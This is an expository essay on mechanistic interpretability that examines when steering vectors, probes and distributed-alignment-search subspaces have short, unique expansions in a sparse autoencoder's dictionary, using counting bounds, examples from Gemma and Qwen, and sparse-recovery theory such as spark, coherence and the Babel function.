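# When a causal direction can be written sparsely in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary

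## Causal directions, learned dictionaries and the question that joins them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a neural network produce its output. Much of this work concerns directions in the network's internal state. Researchers can find directions along which a push changes the network's behaviour, for example by making a chatbot refuse more requests or agree more readily with its user. They also train sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn a long list of directions (a dictionary) and rebuild each internal state by adding up a few of them. Researchers hope that every entry in the dictionary stands for something a person could name. If so, a direction that changes behaviour ought to be a sum of a few entries, and those entries would explain what the direction does. Attempts to use dictionaries this way have had mixed results, partly because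 "can a few entries express this direction?" combines several questions that can have different answers.

### Activations and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, every layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one token position. The smallest version of Gemma 2, an open model that appears throughout this literature, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers each (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024).

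Finding information in an activation does not show that the network uses it. To show that, researchers intervene: they overwrite part of the activation, let the rest of the network run as usual and look at what happens to the output. A toy network in Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes a good example. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer has two neurons and holds the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

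h = x₁ · (0.94, 0.34) + x₂ · (−0.34, 0.94)

The network answers "true" when the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. To test whether the first neuron holds the first input, we run the network on a base input of (0, 1), for which the answer is false, and on a source input of (1, 1). We then copy the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run. If that neuron held the first input, the network should now behave as if it had received (1, 1) and answer true. But the neurons add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays false. If we instead copy only the component along (0.94, 0.34), leaving the perpendicular component unchanged, the sum is 1.88 and the answer becomes true. The network holds the first input along this direction, which involves both neurons.

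Geiger and colleagues call this copying step an interchange intervention. A causal direction is one that passes such a test, meaning that changing the activation along it alters the output in a specific way. If one direction is not enough, a small set of directions spans a causal subspace.

### Why directions, and why so many

The toy hidden layer is a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by a property of the input. According to the linear representation hypothesis, hidden layers in real networks have much the same form. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, write this as x = Az, where z lists how strongly each property is present and each column of A is the direction for one property. These properties are called features, such as that the text is a question, that it is about dogs, or that a number should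 come next.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, report a small, simple test on one image network. The network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, added together, were close to its activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. Barez and colleagues judge the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list cases where the network's representation is not linear.

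A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than 2,304. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Measuring one feature then picks up a little of the others, but this interference stays tolerable if few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that with at most k of m features active, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to estimate every feature by a simple projection. Because m enters only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Whether language models do this is less settled than the idea's popularity suggests. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that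 this can also happen without superposition.

### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method is a difference of means. Researchers write n pairs of prompts, one of each pair showing a behaviour (y⁺) and the other not (y⁻), record the activation a for both, and average the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

The result is a steering vector, which pushes the model towards the behaviour when added to the activations while the model runs. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) built one for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They used 340 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, and the two versions in each pair ended in different answer letters.

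A linear probe is a vector w fitted so that its inner product with the activation estimates a feature's strength:

⟨w, x⟩ ≈ z

Probes are easy to train and widely used, but an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. It may not point in the direction of the feature it measures. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A probe for "cat" that doesn't respond to "happy" has to be perpendicular to the "happy" direction, which makes it (1, −0.75). Adding this probe vector to an activation adds about 1.56 units of "cat" and removes about 0.94 of "happy". Garg and colleagues draw the same general distinction between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector. So a probe becomes a candidate causal direction only after somebody has intervened along it, and even a probe for a single feature can be a mixture of several feature directions.

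Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, builds the intervention into the search. The researcher first writes down a small causal model of the task, with named intermediate variables, and works out from it what the output should become if one variable took its value from a different input. DAS then looks for a subspace where swapping the contents has that effect. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning by editing activations, has a compact formula for the swap:

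b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the base activation, s the source activation, and R a matrix of r perpendicular unit-length rows that span the subspace. Rs − Rb is the difference between source and base inside the subspace, and Rᵀ maps it back to the full space. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. Gradient descent adjusts R while the network's weights stay frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the procedure as ordinary activation patching in a transformed basis.

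The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal). DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with an accuracy of up to 1.00, while the best group of neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60. They also ran DAS on randomly initialised networks that performed at chance on the task. It failed on small ones, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was enough random structure to search through. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the search space is very large.

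When r is greater than one, the individual rows of R mean little, because rotating them within the subspace doesn't change RᵀR and so doesn't change the swap. For a causal subspace, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether a few dictionary entries span it than whether each row has a short expansion.

### The sparse autoencoder

All three methods start from a behaviour or variable that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from nothing but a large pile of activations. In the notation used from here on, with the equations that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give in *Gemma Scope*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

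c = σ(Ex + β)

x̂ = Dc + β′

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds a bias β and applies an activation rule σ. The result is the code c, a list of m coefficients, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of the columns of D, weighted by these coefficients, plus another bias. D is the dictionary, and its columns, which training holds at unit length, are the atoms. One encoder unit together with its atom is a latent. Lieberum and colleagues use that word to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features the network is thought to have. The distinction matters here because the two may not match.

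Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on codes that use too many latents. Three versions of the rule σ, which enforces the zeros, are in common use. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold learned for each latent unchanged and zeroes the rest. Early SAEs paired ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which also shrinks coefficients that should stay large. TopK and JumpReLU largely separate the choice of latents from the estimation of their coefficients. The coefficients are never negative in any of these designs, so an SAE cannot subtract an atom from its reconstruction.

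Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total. A common one for the 2,304-dimensional model has 16,384 atoms, about seven per dimension, and the widest has about a million. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) cover the Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*, with a similar range of widths and a target of 10 to 150 active latents per activation. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is overcomplete, and if its atoms span the space, every vector can be written as a combination of them in infinitely many ways.

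### The question and its four parts

A steering vector for Gemma 2 2B is a list of 2,304 numbers that changes the model's behaviour, but nobody can interpret it by reading the numbers. Mayne and colleagues expect that splitting such vectors into finer parts could help explain why some behaviours are easier to steer than others and why adding two steering vectors together mostly fails. Splitting could also show that a direction doesn't encode what it appears to. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in the language model BERT that appeared to encode whether one word entails another ("dog" entails "mammal"). It split almost perfectly into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, so the network had not stored the relation itself.

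SAEs have not yet supplied this kind of explanation reliably. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, DAS was the best at locating causal variables. Selecting SAE latents did worse than selecting plain neurons and beat only the baselines that use the whole activation vector. DAS's win is unsurprising because it was trained on the causal model's answers, so the loss to plain neurons counts more against SAEs. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a very small SAE on the steering vectors themselves. This may well give useful parts, but the dictionary is then made to fit the vectors. A harder and more informative test is whether a dictionary trained on ordinary activations, without reference to the direction, already contains it.

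Stated precisely: given a direction v and a dictionary D, find a code c with at most k non-zero entries such that

‖v − Dc‖ ≤ ε‖v‖

for some small tolerance ε. The decoder bias drops out whenever v is a difference of activations, since it appears in both reconstructions and cancels. The ban on negative coefficients has to go too. Subtract one non-negative code from another and the result generally has entries of both signs. In Mayne and colleagues' corrigibility data, 51.2% of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt fired more strongly on the prompts without the behaviour.

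The existence question is whether a few dictionary atoms can be combined to reconstruct the direction. If k, the number of atoms allowed, can be as large as 2,304, the answer is trivially yes, because that many linearly independent atoms can reconstruct any vector in a 2,304-dimensional space. The question is therefore only substantive when k is small. SAEs use 10 to 150 latents to reconstruct a whole activation, so that range is a reasonable benchmark for "few".

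A sparse code for v is unique if no other sparse code fits v about as well. Without uniqueness, two expansions may fit about equally well but suggest different explanations of v, so a good fit is no reason to believe either explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe two latents whose directions have a cosine of −0.82, which makes subtracting one similar to adding the other, yet only one of them was closely related to the corrigibility prompts.

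The computational question is whether anyone can find the code in practice. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose ten atoms from 16,384, so checking them all is infeasible even when exactly one is right. The SAE's encoder is a fast substitute, but it was trained on activations, not steering vectors. For the corrigibility vector, it returned nearly the same top latents as for a vector of zeros.

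Dc matches v in causal effect if it does to the network what v does. Suppose v = (10, 1) and the later layers respond only to the second coordinate. The atom (1, 0), multiplied by ten, has a cosine of 0.995 with v but no effect. Even when an expansion steers well, it may be one of many that would.

The geometric parts of the problem use mathematics from signal processing, developed to reconstruct a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries. The classical result, which Garg and colleagues trace to papers from 2006, is that for a suitable matrix with on the order of k log(m/k) rows, every k-sparse code can be recovered exactly by choosing, among all codes that fit the measurements, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. An engineer can choose the measurement matrix, but an SAE's dictionary D is set by training and may differ between runs, so the standard tests of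 suitability (mutual coherence, spark, the null-space property, restricted isometry) have to be applied to D itself. The engineer also assumes that the signal has a sparse code, whereas for a causal direction this has to be established first.

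## Which directions have a short expansion at all

If fifty atoms chosen from the dictionary's 16,384 could closely fit almost any direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, a good fifty-atom fit to a steering vector would be no evidence that the dictionary captures what the vector does. So we first need to know how well the best fifty atoms fit a random direction, picked without looking at the dictionary.

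### How well fifty atoms fit a random direction

Fifty atoms span a subspace of at most fifty dimensions. Their best fit to a unit vector v is the projection of v onto that subspace, and its squared length L is the share of v's squared length that the atoms capture. The cosine between v and the fit is √L, and the relative error is √(1 − L). For one fixed set of k atoms in d dimensions, L averages k/d, which is 2.2% here. But we choose the set after seeing v, from about 1.6 × 10¹⁴⁶ possible sets.

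Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, work out how much this choice can help. For a random v and a single set, L follows a beta distribution. With s = k/d, the chance that L reaches some share t (larger than s) is at most

(t/s)^(k/2) · [(1 − t)/(1 − s)]^((d − k)/2)

By a union bound, the chance that at least one of the sets reaches t is at most this expression multiplied by the number of sets. At t = 0.32, the natural logarithm of the expression is −342.6 and that of the number of sets is 336.7. These sum to −6.0, so the chance is at most 0.25%. At t = 0.316 the product reaches 1, and the bound no longer excludes anything. In practice, fifty atoms capture at most about 0.32 of a random direction's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine near 0.56 and a relative error above 0.8. This holds wherever the atoms point,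 so no training method could produce a dictionary of this size that does better on random directions.

The same calculation for other sizes, still in 2,304 dimensions, gives these ceilings:

| Atoms in the dictionary | Atoms used | Share of squared length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 16,384 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 16,384 | 150 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1,048,576 | 50 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

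These ceilings are loose because the union bound counts every set in full, even though many sets share atoms and cover much the same directions. If the atoms point in random directions, the fifty with the largest inner products with v capture a share of only about 0.19. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) uses a different argument, from data compression theory, to bound the average error of the best fit. Its formula is asymptotic, but at these sizes it puts the captured share at no more than 0.33, which agrees well with the ceilings.

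Current SAEs use up to about 150 latents on a whole activation. With that many atoms, as in the 150-atom row, the counting argument can't rule out a cosine of 0.80 for a direction unrelated to the dictionary. A 150-atom expansion therefore needs a cosine well above 0.80 to be evidence that the direction is related to the dictionary.

Adding atoms only slowly improves how well a few of them can fit an arbitrary direction. Mulayoff and Michaeli's lower bound implies that a dictionary needs at least about 3 × 10¹⁰ atoms per dimension for fifty of them to fit every direction with a relative error of 0.5. The common Gemma dictionary has seven atoms per dimension, and the widest has about 455. Jeong and Kim prove that when the number of atoms grows exponentially with the dimension, a good dictionary gives every vector a sparse approximation. They remark that in compression no representation is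 the true one, and a good dictionary offers several that are about equally accurate. Such a dictionary is ideal for that purpose but would be useless for interpretability, because every direction would have a sparse approximation whether or not it was meaningful.

This baseline's weakness is that it assumes every direction is equally likely. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and SAE training should favor placing atoms along those directions. If, for illustration, both v and the atoms lay within 500 of the 2,304 dimensions, the fifty-atom ceiling would rise to 0.84, a cosine of 0.92. A fairer comparison for a steering vector is therefore a random vector with the same covariance as the activations, or the difference in activations between two arbitrary groups of prompts.

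*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors with random vectors in LLaVA-Next, a model that handles both images and text. Each steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations for two image classes. Fewer than 100 atoms from a dictionary of about 32,000 approximated these vectors well, while random vectors were much harder to approximate. By the union bound, 100 atoms from that dictionary can't approximate a uniformly random direction with a cosine above about 0.59. The steering vectors are clearly not typical directions, but it is harder to say how much they are easier to approximate because they lie where activations vary most, and how much because they match particular atoms.

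### Why a difference of means might be sparse

A short expansion, then, needs a reason. For a difference of means there is one, and it follows from the definition of the SAE. Write each activation as its reconstruction plus whatever the SAE misses:

x = Dc + β′ + e

Now average over the prompts that show the behaviour, average over those that don't, and subtract. The bias cancels and leaves

v = D Δc + Δe

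where Δc is the difference between the two mean codes and Δe the difference between the two mean errors. This is an identity, true of any SAE, good or bad. It gives v a short expansion when Δc has only a few large entries and Δe is small. In other words, the contrast between the prompts must change few features much, and the dictionary must have atoms for the ones it changes. If either condition fails, a short expansion would have to come from a coincidence.

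Take a contrast that changes three coefficients by 1 and two hundred others by 0.05, with no error. If the atoms are nearly orthogonal, squared lengths add:

3 × 1² + 200 × 0.05² = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5

The three main atoms capture 3/3.5, or about 86%, of the squared length. This gives a cosine of 0.93 and a relative error of 0.38, which would be a good result for three atoms, even though the expansion omits 98.5% of the coefficients that changed.

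Small changes like these can come from random differences between prompts, which average out with more data, or from systematic differences, which don't. If an irrelevant latent's coefficient differs within a pair of prompts by a random amount with standard deviation 1, its mean difference over n pairs has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 400 pairs that is 0.05, as in the example. (Mayne and colleagues' corrigibility vector came from 340 pairs.) With 10,000 pairs it falls to 0.01, and the three main atoms would capture more than 99%. But if the prompts that show the behaviour are also longer, ruder or more often about chemistry, those differences stay in v however many pairs there are, and a long expansion may accurately describe a badly controlled contrast.

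Even when atoms are nearly orthogonal, many negligible coefficients can add up to most of the vector if the atoms' small cosines have the same sign. For example, if the two hundred minor atoms all have a cosine of 0.05 with one another, their contributions add up along the direction they share. Their combined squared length is then 5.5 instead of 0.5, and the three main atoms capture only about 35% of the total. Small cosines with mixed signs don't cause this problem.

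The error term Δe need not vanish either, though it would average out if the SAE's errors were unrelated to the content of the prompts. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the error into three parts, which are features absent from the dictionary, a linear part and a nonlinear part, and notes that larger SAEs might not eliminate all of it. An absent feature that differs between the two sets of prompts contributes to Δe. If part of the error is a linear function of the activation, Mx for some matrix M, it contributes Mv to Δe, and averaging over more prompts will not remove it.

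*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) describes a case where both terms cause problems. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on one layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot, with identical settings and 32,768 latents each. One used the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other used chatbot conversations. The target was the refusal direction, which is the mean activation at the end of harmful requests minus the mean at the end of harmless ones.

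They first computed D Δc with every latent included, so the result differed from v only by Δe. The conversation SAE's result was much closer to v than the web-text SAE's. Then they kept only the latents with the largest entries in Δc and refitted the coefficients. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate v better than a single latent from the conversation SAE.

Neither the largest entries of Δc nor the variance explained would have predicted such a gap. The three largest entries were similar in size (1.55, 0.92 and −0.79 for the conversation SAE, 1.18, 0.99 and −0.84 for the web-text one). On chat data, the two SAEs explained similar shares of the variance in activations, 81% and 75%. That measure is an average over all the data, so it need not reflect Δe, which concerns one contrast. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for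 an SAE to devote a latent to them. With a suitable dictionary, a refusal direction can be very compressible. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (neverix and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed one from just two latents.

Some steering methods use the identity to choose which latents to steer with. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes one that keeps the few largest and the few most negative entries of Δc, sets the rest to zero and builds the steering vector from what remains. Another scores each latent by the size of its mean change divided by the sum of its variances on the two sets of prompts. The two methods can pick very different latents. A latent whose mean changes by 0.1, with a variance of 0.001 on each set, scores 50, while one whose mean changes by 1, with a variance of 0.5 on each set, scores only 1, although it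 contributes a hundred times as much squared length to v. The score favours latents whose activations reliably distinguish the two sets of prompts, even if those latents contribute little to v.

### Directions that write a feature and directions that read it

The same distinction applies to directions. Adding a feature's representation vector (its atom, in a dictionary) to an activation writes the feature, and taking the activation's inner product with the feature's probe vector reads it. As in the earlier "cat" and "happy" example, the probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' representation vectors but doesn't have to point along that of its own feature.

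Take two atoms, d₁ and d₂, at an angle of 60 degrees, so that their inner product is 0.5. A probe p₁ for the first feature must have an inner product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. In the plane of the two atoms, only one vector qualifies:

p₁ = 1.33 d₁ − 0.67 d₂

The direction that writes the feature uses one atom. The direction that reads it uses two, one with a negative sign, although it concerns the first feature alone. In linear algebra p₁ is a dual vector, defined by its inner products with the whole set of atoms. With thousands of atoms, a dual vector may need a correction for every atom that overlaps with its own, so it can be dense, with coefficients of both signs. (An overcomplete dictionary makes exact zeros impossible in general, and both Garg and colleagues and Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, bound how many features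 a network can keep readable in this way.)

A short approximation can be close to the exact probe and still not work as a probe. In a dictionary of a hundred atoms, each pair at 60 degrees, the exact probe for the first feature is 1.98 times its own atom minus 0.02 times each of the other ninety-nine. If we keep the first atom and any ten of the others and refit the coefficients, the result has a cosine of 0.96 with the exact probe, but it responds by 0.083 to each of the eighty-nine features we dropped. If twenty of those are active at strength 1, they add 1.67 to the reading, whereas the probe's own feature would add 1 at that strength.

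Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how far apart the two kinds of direction are in practice. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared directions of the form

w ∝ (C + λI)⁻¹ v

where v is the difference of means, C the covariance of the activations within each group of texts, and λ a number that controls how much the covariance counts. A small λ gives a direction adapted to telling the groups apart, and a very large one gives back v. In each model they looked at truthfulness and sentiment, and set the strength of steering so that every direction disturbed the model equally on unrelated text.

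The best probe ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, against 60 to 89% for v. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to v than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference for the true answer 21 to 64% as much as v did. The evidence for sentiment is less clear. The best probe steered about as well as v, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better, but this gain shrank or vanished when the directions were found using texts that matched those used for steering.

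Their formula also shows what happens to the expansion. Suppose the features vary independently within each group, feature i with variance uᵢ, and ignore the SAE's errors. Then C is the sum of uᵢdᵢdᵢᵀ over all features, and (C + λI)w = v rearranges to

w = (1/λ) [v − Σ uᵢ ⟨dᵢ, w⟩ dᵢ]

The probe w is the steering vector v minus a correction for every feature that varies within the groups and overlaps with the probe. Even if v consists of three atoms, w can involve hundreds. Raising λ shrinks the corrections relative to v, so directions nearer the end of the family where steering works better should have shorter expansions. Sadeghi and Becker didn't expand their directions in a dictionary, so this remains a prediction.

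One can convert a reading direction back before looking for its atoms. Sadeghi and Becker use a result from brain imaging that multiplying a linear probe by the covariance of the data gives the pattern that goes with it. For the unregularised probe (λ = 0, when C has an inverse), this pattern is proportional to v. In the 60-degree example with independent features, multiplying p₁ by the covariance gives exactly a multiple of d₁, and the spurious second atom disappears. If the features are correlated, the result also contains the directions of features that tend to occur with the first, as a difference of means would.

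In the most extreme case, a probe has almost no short expansion. Garg and colleagues construct features with representation vectors cᵢ + λa and probe vectors cᵢ + λb, where all the cᵢ, a and b are nearly perpendicular unit vectors and λ is now just a scale factor. With λ = 3, each probe's dot product is about 1 with its own feature's representation vector and about 0 with the others. But nine tenths of the probe's squared length lies along b, which is nearly perpendicular to every representation vector, so a few atoms can capture little of it. This construction requires long vectors. If the atoms have unit length and a probe's dot product with its own atom is 1, the cosine between them is 1 divided by the probe's length. A probe much longer than 1 is therefore unlikely to have a short expansion.

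An SAE contains both kinds of vector, since the rows of the encoder matrix E read features from the activations and the atoms of D write them back. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been confused about which of the two is a feature's "true" direction, when a feature can have both. Probes and encoder rows are read directions, so a dense fit to either is weak evidence that the dictionary lacks the feature, and the fit should start from a write direction instead.

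### When the causal object is a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) falls between the two cases, because it reads and writes with the same vectors. In one dimension, with a unit vector u, its swap gives b + u⟨u, s − b⟩. Suppose we want to swap only the first feature of the 60-degree pair. If u lies along d₁, the swap writes in the right direction but by the wrong amount, because the reading includes half of any difference in the second feature. If u lies along p₁, the reading depends only on the first feature, but the swap adds d₁ − 0.5 d₂ for every unit of difference, which changes the second feature as well. When the atoms overlap, no single u both reads and writes the first feature correctly. Gradient descent will find some compromise, so a DAS direction may mix in neighbouring atoms even when the dictionary has one atom that writes exactly the variable the researcher wanted.

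When the subspace has more than one dimension, the number of atoms in each row of R doesn't determine how many atoms the whole subspace needs. Ten rows with ten-atom expansions might all use the same ten atoms, which would then describe the whole ten-dimensional subspace. Or each row might use ten atoms of its own, and the subspace would need a hundred. The count per row also depends on how the rows are rotated. In the second case, a rotation could spread each row over up to a hundred atoms without changing the subspace or the swap.

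So sparsity has to be defined for the subspace as a whole. An r-dimensional subspace V has a k-atom expansion with tolerance ε if every unit vector in V lies within ε of the span of a single fixed set of k atoms, where k ≥ r. When r = 1, this reduces to the definition for a single direction.

We can check the tolerance with principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of Q form an orthonormal basis for the span of the chosen atoms, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of RQ, which don't change when the rows of R rotate. The tolerance holds if the sine of the largest angle is at most ε. Equivalently, we can write Rᵀ ≈ DC, where C is now a matrix with one column of coefficients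 per dimension, and count the atoms with a non-zero coefficient in any column. Rotation doesn't change this shared support either.

The largest angle matters because the average can be high even when the atoms miss one dimension of V entirely. If their span contains nine dimensions of V and is perpendicular to the tenth, it captures 90% of the squared length on average. A good average is still much harder to reach by chance for ten directions than for one. With the same dictionary as before, the counting argument shows that fifty shared atoms can capture only about 8% of the squared length of ten random directions on average, compared with 32% for one direction.

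*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025), a proposal for social-science experiments with texts, estimates a concept's subspace from pairs of texts that differ mainly in that concept. It computes the difference in activations for each pair and keeps the leading principal components of these differences. As in the derivation for differences of means, each difference is D times a change in the code, plus a change in the error. If the pairs change the same few latents in different proportions, the subspace has a small shared support. DAS does not guarantee this, because it chooses its subspace for the effect of the swap on the output.

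Sood also proposes splitting the pairs into two random halves, estimating the subspace from each, and measuring the principal angles between the two estimates. It makes sense to do this before looking for atoms. If the estimates differ by 30 degrees in some dimension, an expansion that fits one of them to within a relative error of 0.1 is mostly fitting sampling noise in that half.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bounds the smallest principal angle between the spans of two supports. If the supports share no atoms, and combining their atoms changes the squared length of the code by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, the cosine of that angle is at most 2δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.1, the spans are at least 79 degrees apart, and no direction can be approximated in both with a relative error below 0.6.

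## When a short expansion is the only one

Even if fifty atoms fit a steering vector far better than chance allows, another fifty might fit it just as well. Researchers in signal processing have found several conditions on a dictionary that rule this out. The conditions are stated for a fixed, known matrix, so they apply to an SAE's dictionary however it was trained.

### One vector with two codes

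Take three perpendicular atoms of unit length, d₁, d₂ and d₃, and a fourth halfway between the first two:

d₄ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2

The vector v = d₁ + d₂ then has a two-atom code, (1, 1, 0, 0), and a one-atom code, (0, 0, 0, √2). Suppose d₁ stands for French text, d₂ for legal text and d₄ for Canada. A researcher subtracts the mean activation on English recipes from the mean on French contracts and gets v. The sparsest expansion uses d₄ alone, so a researcher who relies on sparsity to interpret v would conclude that it is about Canada, although the prompts differ in language and genre. Steering with v can't show which code is right, because both produce the same vector.

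Subtracting one code from the other gives (1, 1, 0, −√2), and the atoms weighted by these coefficients sum to zero. The same is true of the difference between any two codes that produce the same vector. Whether an expansion is unique therefore depends on the dictionary's null space, the set of all codes n with Dn = 0.

### Spark

The simplest way to limit the null space is to count atoms. The spark of a dictionary, a term from Donoho and Elad (2003), is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. The toy dictionary has a spark of 3, because d₁, d₂ and d₄ lie in one plane and no two atoms are parallel.

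Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a short proof that every vector has at most one code of k or fewer atoms if and only if the spark is above 2k. If a vector had two different codes with at most k atoms each, their difference would be a null-space code with at most 2k non-zero entries, which is impossible when the spark is above 2k. Conversely, if some 2k or fewer atoms are dependent, we can move half of the terms to the other side of the equation to get a vector with two codes of at most k atoms each.

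By this standard, uniqueness is easy to get. With probability 1, a dictionary of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a spark of 2,305, the highest possible value. If a direction has an exact code with at most 1,152 atoms in such a dictionary, no other exact code for it is as short. Trained weights are unlikely to satisfy an exact linear relation by accident, so a trained dictionary without duplicate atoms may well have a spark close to 2,305.

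Spark concerns only exact codes. Tilting d₄ by one degree into a fourth dimension makes the four atoms linearly independent, so no vector has more than one exact code. Yet √2 d₄ still approximates d₁ + d₂ with a relative error of just 0.017, which is a closer fit than anyone expects an SAE's atoms to give for a steering vector. A useful guarantee therefore has to exclude atoms that are almost linearly dependent.

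### Coherence and the Babel function

Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. It is easy to compute, and it gives a lower bound on spark. Suppose p atoms, weighted by non-zero coefficients, sum to zero. Take the inner product of this sum with the atom whose coefficient a is largest in absolute value. That atom contributes a, and each of the other p − 1 contributes at most μ|a|. They can cancel a only if (p − 1)μ ≥ 1, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. It follows that a code is unique if its number of atoms satisfies

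k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

In the toy dictionary, μ is 0.71 and the right-hand side is 1.21, so the theorem covers only one-atom codes. The spark condition gives the same limit here.

An overcomplete dictionary can't make μ arbitrarily small. By the Welch bound, m atoms in d dimensions have a coherence of at least

√[(m − d)/(d(m − 1))]

For d = 2,304 and m = 16,384 this is 0.0193, which makes the right-hand side of the uniqueness condition 26.4. The coherence theorem therefore cannot guarantee uniqueness for expansions of more than 26 atoms in a dictionary of this size, however it is trained. Widening the dictionary to about a million atoms would lower the limit only to 24. If the atoms are random directions, the largest absolute cosine among the 134 million pairs is typically about 0.12, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to four atoms, although spark guarantees it up to 1,152.

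Coherence is therefore a poor guide to when ambiguity starts, and a dictionary with lower coherence can even become ambiguous at a smaller number of atoms. In 2,304 dimensions, a vector of 48 evenly spaced spikes of equal height is also a sum of 48 complex sinusoids. In a dictionary of single spikes and sinusoids, this vector has two 48-atom codes with no atom in common, although the dictionary's coherence is only 1/48. A dictionary of random directions has almost six times that coherence, but its exact codes are unique up to 1,152 atoms.

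Trained dictionaries have a more basic problem, which is that a single pair of atoms with an absolute cosine of 1/3 or more reduces the guarantee to one-atom expansions for the whole dictionary. The guarantee then means only that no two atoms are parallel. Mayne and colleagues' pair from a Gemma 2 dictionary has a cosine of −0.82, which gives a bound of (1 + 1/0.82)/2 = 1.11. Such pairs aren't surprising, because SAE coefficients can't be negative. As *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* explains, to represent both directions along a line, an SAE has to learn two nearly opposite atoms, and coherence counts them as nearly identical.

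The condition still appears in current theory. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an idealised sparse decoder captures a curved set of activations, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, if k atoms span the flat space containing it and μ < 1/(2k − 1). This is the classical condition rearranged. A circle lies in a plane, so k is 2 and μ must be below 1/3. The theorem no longer applies to the circle if any two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/3 or more, even if those atoms have nothing to do with days of the week.

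Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, calls coherence potentially "downright misleading" when most cosines are tiny, and replaces it with the cumulative coherence, also known as the Babel function. For each k, μ₁(k) is the largest total of absolute cosines between one atom and k others. Tropp proves that every k-atom code is unique, and that two standard algorithms find it, if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1

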